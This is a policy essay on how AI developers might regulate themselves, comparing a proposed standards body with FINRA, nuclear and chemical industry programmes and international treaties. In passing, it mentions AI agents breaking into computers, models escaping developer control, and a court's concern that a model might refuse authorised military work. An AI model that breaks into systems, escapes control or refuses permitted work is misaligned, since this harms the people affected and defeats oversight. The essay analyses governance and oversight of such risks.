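The sources also said that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and decided to act without the government because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). This is plausible, since President Trump chose self-policing a few days later. But it is also the explanation that makes the companies look best, and no official has confirmed it on the record in these accounts.

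Later reports added that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes its main task as setting practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made in public. Such benchmarks would be valuable even if the body could not punish companies. For example, it could define "employee-like access" for evaluators.

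The body would probably start without Meta, the founders' closest large rival, because Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

The founders do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive by early December. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a body modelled on FINRA among the ideas people had suggested. The Accord's signatories, including the three founders, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose those auditors before the new body can certify any.

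### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which fund it mainly through fees. It writes rules of conduct, examines brokerages' books and fines firms that break the rules. It can also expel a firm or bar a person from the industry. It took its present form in 2007, but its powers go back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers form self-regulatory associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

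With few exceptions, a firm that buys and sells securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. Firms could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead until Congress removed that option in 1983. An expelled firm therefore loses most or all of its business, so FINRA can impose very large penalties before a firm would choose to leave.

The SEC in turn controls FINRA. It must approve most new rules, it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and it can change FINRA's rules or remove officers who fail to enforce them. The Constitution may also require this supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a company out of business without that review.

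Membership in the planned AI body would be voluntary, and no regulator would supervise it. Anthropic could resign and release an untested model the next day. The founders could make this harder by signing a contract that requires six months' notice and a large deposit, though competition law would limit which rules they could enforce by contract. FINRA has considerable protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it, and a purely private body would lack that protection.

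A standards body run by the developers would also have far fewer members than FINRA. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms and lose little of its fee income. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shared the costs of a standards body equally, expelling one of them would cost the body a third of its income. FINRA's disciplinary panels usually include people from the industry. If the three developers did the same, people from OpenAI and Google would have to judge a case against Anthropic.

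### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have shown that an industry body can have real influence without a law requiring membership. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

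INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant, usually for about two weeks. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. In the period Rees studied, INPO kept the ratings from the public but announced them at a closed annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face colleagues who all knew it.

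Operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if damages from a serious accident at any reactor exceed the owner's insurance, so each company had a financial interest in how carefully the others worked.

The operators also had to fear the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers had done too little in response. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that staff had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended partly on the Commission, which had powers that INPO lacked.

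Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by 2000. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Rees's study gives good evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies, but it cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

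### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a comparable shock in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. During the 1990s, however, the association did not require outside inspections, and it is not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

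Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Plants above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to a federal register. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by each chemical's toxicity and compared each plant with what was normal for its size and industry. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly.

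A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. Lenox and Jennifer Nash found in 2003 that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. They compared four trade association programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep heavier polluters out.

Later research was more mixed. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, they estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. Both estimates depend on how well their method accounted for companies' decisions to join, but the difference is plausible because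 an explosion is expensive for the company that causes it and widely publicised, whereas lawful emissions mostly harm the neighbours and attract little attention.

If AI developers respond to the same incentives, a weak standards body might reduce visible accidents, such as agents breaking into a customer's systems. It would probably do less to reduce dangers that develop unnoticed during training, or that harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

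### Which conditions made the difference

Both industries began their programmes after a disaster that frightened every company, so fear of a shared disaster cannot explain why one industry's body had so much more influence over its members than the other's. The table compares the two industries' other conditions with what people have reported about the AI body.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI body |
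|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Mostly the member itself | Certified auditors, perhaps also the body's own testers |
| Who sees the results | All the chief executives, and the insurer | Mainly the member and the association | Not reported |
| Cost of leaving | Trouble with insurance and closer attention from the regulator | Loss of the association's services and good name | Probably some damage to reputation |
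| Regulator behind it | Could shut a plant | Enforced pollution law but not the codes | None planned |
| Competition between members | Little, since most sold power in their own regions | Considerable | Intense |

Two cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but competition is probably the hardest for AI developers to change. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by showing an engineer from Illinois how it ran its reactor, but OpenAI would be foolish to let Google's engineers watch it train a model. A standards body for AI would therefore have to use independent evaluators instead of peer inspectors like INPO's, and those evaluators would need access that OpenAI has so far been reluctant to give.

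It would be easier to discourage developers from leaving. Insurers could charge non-members more, as the nuclear insurer did, and large customers could each decide to buy only from members. Engineers might also prefer to work for members. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. A developer expelled for skipping tests might find it harder to hire, though a large enough salary could overcome many people's objections.

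The US government has shown that it can intervene as a regulator, but not predictably. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic temporarily cut off its latest models, and the White House reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Peach Bottom's owner could see what the nuclear regulator expected before the plant reopened. An AI developer has much less reason to believe that a good rating from an industry body would prevent government intervention, or that a bad one would prompt it.

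### Who would control the body

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A standards body founded, funded and staffed by developers is at risk of this from the start. It may be lenient with its members or write rules that mainly hurt companies outside it.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made the second complaint when he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's later plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", because large developers can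 absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. A standards body could partly answer Sacks by charging fees in proportion to revenue and exempting small models from the most expensive tests, but these measures would not reduce the risk that the body would be lenient towards its founders.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows how serious leniency can become. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the expense of investors. The SEC investigated and reported in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. In a settlement, the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement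 and to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry.

An AI standards body could reserve board seats for outsiders from the start. A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal would put a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on the boards of AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A standards body could appoint similar people, but they would need a majority, staff who report to them and a budget that the developers cannot cut after an unwelcome finding. If the founding developers renewed their funding every year, any of them could threaten to withhold it.

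Publishing the findings would help outsiders notice leniency. INPO kept its ratings secret so that plant workers would speak frankly, and the public could tolerate this because a government regulator inspected the same plants. If the AI body were purely private, no regulator would be inspecting the developers as well. The body could publish whether each developer had followed each rule while withholding technical details that might help attackers or spur rivals to hurry. Even then, a determined company may be able to meet a rule's wording but not its purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find very hard to game if they chose to.

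The remaining safeguard is a government that can act when the body does not. Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would provide a limited version of this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report within 72 hours any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but the judge could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The bill might stop a catastrophe, but the department could not use it to get a model halted merely because the developer had skipped twenty days of a thirty-day test.

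California may go further. In November it published proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the developers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such monitors would answer part of the capture objection, as long as the developers did not choose them.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Amodei seems to agree. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". A private body could still be worth starting before Congress acts, because it could develop common tests and train auditors for use under a later law. American securities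 dealers did something similar when they formed a voluntary organisation in 1936, two years before the Maloney Act. It became the National Association of Securities Dealers, which registered with the SEC in 1939.

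## Where the comparison with coalitions of states fails

American brokers waited two years for a law to back their association, and AI developers may wait longer. States manage without any such law. No legislature can give orders to France or China, yet they sign joint declarations and keep a good many treaties. This suggests a hopeful argument about developers:

1. Independent states with opposed interests issue joint declarations and keep treaties with one another.
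2. AI developers are also independent of one another and have opposed interests.
3. Developers can therefore issue joint declarations and keep treaty-like promises too.

People in the industry have made looser versions of this comparison. In 2017 Brad Smith of Microsoft asked governments for a "Digital Geneva Convention" against cyberattacks and wanted technology companies to act as "a neutral Digital Switzerland". In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, expected the world to need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) inspects nuclear sites under agreements with states. The three also suggested a collective agreement, backed by a similar agency, to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year.

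The argument holds for declarations. Microsoft and 33 other companies signed a Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018, promising not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses online, and AI developers have signed several joint texts since. The argument is much weaker for treaties, because it requires that a developer can bind itself for as long as a state can, that no higher authority can overrule its promise, that the law lets it agree, that its partners will still exist in a few years, and that it can respond when one of them cheats. States meet these conditions only roughly, so developers should be judged by whether they do noticeably worse.

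### What makes a treaty binding

Most treaty law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement "between States" that international law governs, whatever the parties call it, so even an exchange of letters can qualify. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept").

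Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If Canada promised by treaty to publish the results of AI tests and its parliament then banned publication, Canada would still owe the other parties those results. The one narrow exception is for a state whose consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties.

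France never joined the Convention and the United States never ratified it, but international courts treat its main rules as custom that binds them anyway. These rules are not always enforced. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because officials had not told them of their treaty right to contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas courts did not have to obey the order unless Congress passed a law requiring it. Texas executed José Medellín that August. Under Article 27 the United States could not use its domestic law as an excuse, but the ICJ had no way to stop the execution.

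Developers are not states, so a promise between them cannot be a treaty. A contract between a company and a government is not a treaty either, as the International Court of Justice ruled in *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952). Iran had granted a British oil company a 60-year concession in 1933, and Britain sued after Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. Iran had accepted the court's authority only over disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments because it had settled their dispute at the League of Nations. The judges decided by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction. They called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", and Britain was not a party to it.

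### A text signed by both states and companies

After *Anglo-Iranian Oil*, whatever France promised OpenAI in the Paris Call, or OpenAI promised France, is not a treaty obligation.

The Paris Call could in principle still be a treaty among the six states that signed it, because a text's wording can matter more than what a minister intended. In 1994 the ICJ held that minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to make one.

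The Call's wording suggests that it is not a treaty, because states and companies make the same promises together. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published assigns responsibility to everyone involved in AI "based on their role in this ecosystem". States that want to bind each other usually sign as states and specify what each owes. A court would most likely treat the Call as a political declaration, even among the governments. If it were a treaty, Canada and Finland would owe it to each other to carry it out, but Anthropic and Mistral would still have no obligations under it.

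A government and a company can make an enforceable contract. In 1977 an arbitrator ordered Libya to honour its contracts with two American oil companies whose operations it had nationalised, and Libya settled by supplying oil worth $152 million. Those contracts contained precise duties and an arbitration clause. A promise to help build "a common framework" for evaluating models is much less precise, so an arbitrator would find it harder to decide whether a party had broken it.

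Article 27 also has no counterpart for companies. Finland could not cite its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But if the US government used export controls to stop OpenAI from adding its test results to the Paris repository, OpenAI would have to obey, and it would have a good excuse to offer the other signatories.

### Promises that outlast the people who made them

A treaty binds a state's next government until the state withdraws by the agreed procedure, but a company's voluntary promise may not survive a change of owner. Twitter signed the European Union's strengthened code of practice on disinformation in June 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and it left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, could do little except point out that legal duties would apply from August.

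Shareholders are a subtler problem. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November flotation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and its new shareholders expect a return. They cannot easily vote a safety promise away, because the company's trustees elect most of its directors. Even at an ordinary American company, directors have wide discretion to decide what serves shareholders in the long run, so their legal duties rarely forbid a safety promise. But new managers can cite those duties as a respectable reason for dropping one.

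States also reverse their commitments. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2018 President Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama had made without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. By contrast, a company's contracts remain binding under a new chief executive, and normally after a takeover, because the company itself is the party to them.

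Comparing a state's treaties with a company's pledges is misleading, because a pledge is about as easy to break as a government's political declaration, and a contract is in some ways harder to break than a treaty. Developers could make more durable promises than they have so far, but only where competition law allows a contract.

### When a government punishes a safety rule

No one has legal authority over the United States or China. The UN Security Council can give binding orders to most countries, but these two can veto them. Every AI developer, however, is subject to at least one government, and that government's authority can affect the developer's safety promises, as Anthropic found in 2026.

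Claude was already running on classified American military systems when the Department of Defense asked to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he issued the formal determination four days later. Officials normally reserve the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

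No rival of Anthropic is known to have stopped selling to the department in protest. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman said that the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though he later admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Musk's company had already accepted the department's terms. Employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and Microsoft backed Anthropic in court. But a joint refusal to sell might have been an illegal boycott, so the law discouraged the companies from acting together as allied states can.

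The department had issued designations under two statutes, and the courts disagreed about whether they were lawful. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as a violation of free speech. She found that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department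 considered authorised.

That reasoning could apply to much more than surveillance and weapons. Any safeguard a developer builds into a model might prevent some task that a military customer wants done. Seventeen former national security officials argued to the court in October that no company can keep a commitment to safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

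Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor, Adevărul reports. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have answered the petition by early December. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company's products were "definitely supply chain risks".

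The punishment has had limits. It applies to the department's work but not to the rest of the federal government. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars of business, but it still had a record flotation. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. While the administration was punishing Anthropic for one kind of safety rule, it was also asking the company for another kind. Four days after the appeals court ruled against him, Amodei signed the White House Accord beside the President.

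A government with authority over the developers mainly threatens promises it dislikes. The US government wants testing for biological weapons, so it would be unlikely to punish three developers for promising one another to do it. If the three had instead promised one another to refuse surveillance work, a government department could have offered a large contract to whichever broke the promise first.

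Powerful states also put pressure on weaker ones. New Zealand began refusing visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the mid-1980s. The United States suspended its security guarantee in 1986, and New Zealand wrote the ban into law the next year. Anthropic has likewise kept its rule and suffered consequences for it. But the United States had no lawful way to make New Zealand open its ports, whereas Congress could pass a statute forcing an American company to supply the military.

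### Limits that states may agree on and companies may not

The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, have for decades agreed to limit production jointly. Executives of private oil companies who did this in the United States would risk prison. A machinists' union sued OPEC over fuel prices in 1978, but in 1981 a federal appeals court refused to judge the conduct of foreign governments. A coalition of states can therefore lawfully agree to limit output, which is almost exactly the agreement that is riskiest for AI developers.

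Governments can pass this freedom on to companies. In 1981, when American carmakers were losing customers to Japanese imports, Japan's government agreed to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year. Toyota, Nissan and Honda would have risked antitrust claims by agreeing on that limit themselves. The US Attorney General assured Japan in writing that he would regard the companies as acting under their government's compulsion, which protected them from such claims.

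The same method would work for AI. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit the size of training runs and each made the limit law, OpenAI and DeepSeek could both obey it without speaking to each other. The developers cannot produce that result on their own, even if they want to.

### Members that merge, split and share staff

A state that signs a treaty can usually expect its partners to exist in twenty years, but an AI developer cannot be confident that its partners will exist in two. Inflection AI joined the White House commitments of July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, when most of the people who might have built a dangerous model there already worked for Microsoft, another signatory.

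Employees of an AI developer can also leave to start a new one, whereas a nuclear scientist who dislikes a treaty cannot found a new country. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Founders take much of their knowledge with them but are not bound by their former employer's promises. California makes such departures easy by refusing to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. A strict joint limit could therefore encourage departures. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to stop training larger models, engineers who thought the limit foolish could raise money and start a new company that is not bound by it.

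States do occasionally break up. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after it signed a treaty with the United States to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries. In May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed with the United States to take over the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, and all but Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in December 1994.

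Developers could prepare for similar changes by requiring anyone who buys a signatory to take on its commitments. Such a clause would cover an ordinary takeover, but it would not have covered Inflection, because Microsoft hired its people without buying the company. It would not bind a new start-up either. Staff turnover does help a joint promise in one way, because a company whose engineers keep leaving for rivals will find it hard to hide a breach for long.

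### What a working arms treaty required

The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend or end a two-state treaty if the other state seriously breaches it. States can also impose sanctions and negotiate a right of inspection in advance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how much inspection two hostile governments needed to trust one agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Each government could check the other in several ways:

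- The two sides exchanged lists of every covered missile and launcher, with their locations, and updated them regularly.
- Each could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all.
- Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival in the country and named the site only afterwards. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.
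- Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, day and night.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a forbidden missile, and American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in 2019, and the treaty ended. States do cheat, or at least accuse each other of it, but in this case the alleged cheating began after the inspections had ended, and the 2,692 missiles had already been destroyed.

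AI developers would find this hard to copy. The inspectors were looking for objects longer than a bus that came out of a few known factories, whereas a model is a file that someone with access can copy in hours. A limit on training would be easier to inspect than a limit on capability, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres whose chips outsiders can count. But even that would require a larger inspection effort than exists now. Thirty people could watch a single Soviet factory gate, while METR has six employees inside Anthropic, at Anthropic's invitation, to examine everything from training to internal use.

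Inspection is the easiest part of arms control for developers to borrow, since a company can agree to it by contract. Sanctions are harder to adopt, because rivals that jointly cut off a developer for breaking its commitment may face a boycott claim. Retaliation in kind is lawful, but it works only if rivals notice the breach soon enough.

### What states have agreed about AI

Governments took decades to learn arms control. Their agreements on AI are so far no firmer than the companies' own. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which contained three demands:

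1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

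The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries in a version published by the Dutch government. The United States, China and France were not on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc adds that Britain, Japan and India had not signed either. The text remained open to new signatories, so the list may have grown.

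The Call is a joint statement of opinion, like the letter that AI employees published in July. The signatories asked companies, governments and the UN to act, but promised no particular action of their own. Their demand for mandatory testing is odd as a request to companies, because a company can test its own models but only a government can make testing mandatory. Some signatories could require testing in their own countries, and the EU already has a law, but none of the signatories governs OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

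The two governments that do are holding separate talks. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit in Washington to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November. Beijing kept calling it an AI dialogue, though a Chinese spokesperson said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

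The US and Chinese governments have to decide when to use an AI incident hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need rules requiring its own developers to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. The United States has no national reporting law for developers yet, so its government might learn about the next break-in from news reports.

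The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These are different rules, since a system that shoots down incoming drones by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second.

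VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody can settle the question by reading it. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the point. The new understanding covers more and is harder to hold anyone to. Trump also used his visit to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

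Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

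The developers are arguably ahead of these two governments in some respects, since some of them have tested each other's models and agreed in writing to share warnings. The safer conclusion is that states have not yet shown how to make a binding promise about AI, though an optimist could take the developers' progress as support for the original comparison.

### Where companies are better placed than states

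Developers share some institutions that states lack, including courts they cannot refuse. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. If a California court ordered OpenAI to pay Anthropic for breaking a valid contract, OpenAI could appeal but not veto the judgment, and officials could seize its assets if it refused to pay.

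Companies also operate under a government whose courts can protect them, as Judge Lin did in ruling for Anthropic. No court could order the United States to restore its security guarantee to New Zealand.

The greatest advantage AI developers have over states is a legislature that can bind all the domestic companies at once. In the 1980s, manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, were in a similar position to AI developers today. DuPont, the largest of them, had reason to fear that rivals would take its customers if it stopped production first. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year, and in 1988 US regulators gave each American producer a legal limit on its output. DuPont did not have to trust its competitors or sign anything with them. The protocol also restricted trade with countries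 that stayed out, so a producer had little to gain by moving abroad.

DuPont had an easier choice than an AI developer would, because it expected to sell substitutes for the gases. The legal method does not depend on having substitutes to sell. Congress could order every American developer, including Meta and any company that former OpenAI engineers start next year, to wait thirty days before releasing a new model. The order would also cover a Chinese developer's sales in the United States, but only the Chinese government can order Moonshot AI or Z.ai to delay what they train and release in Beijing.
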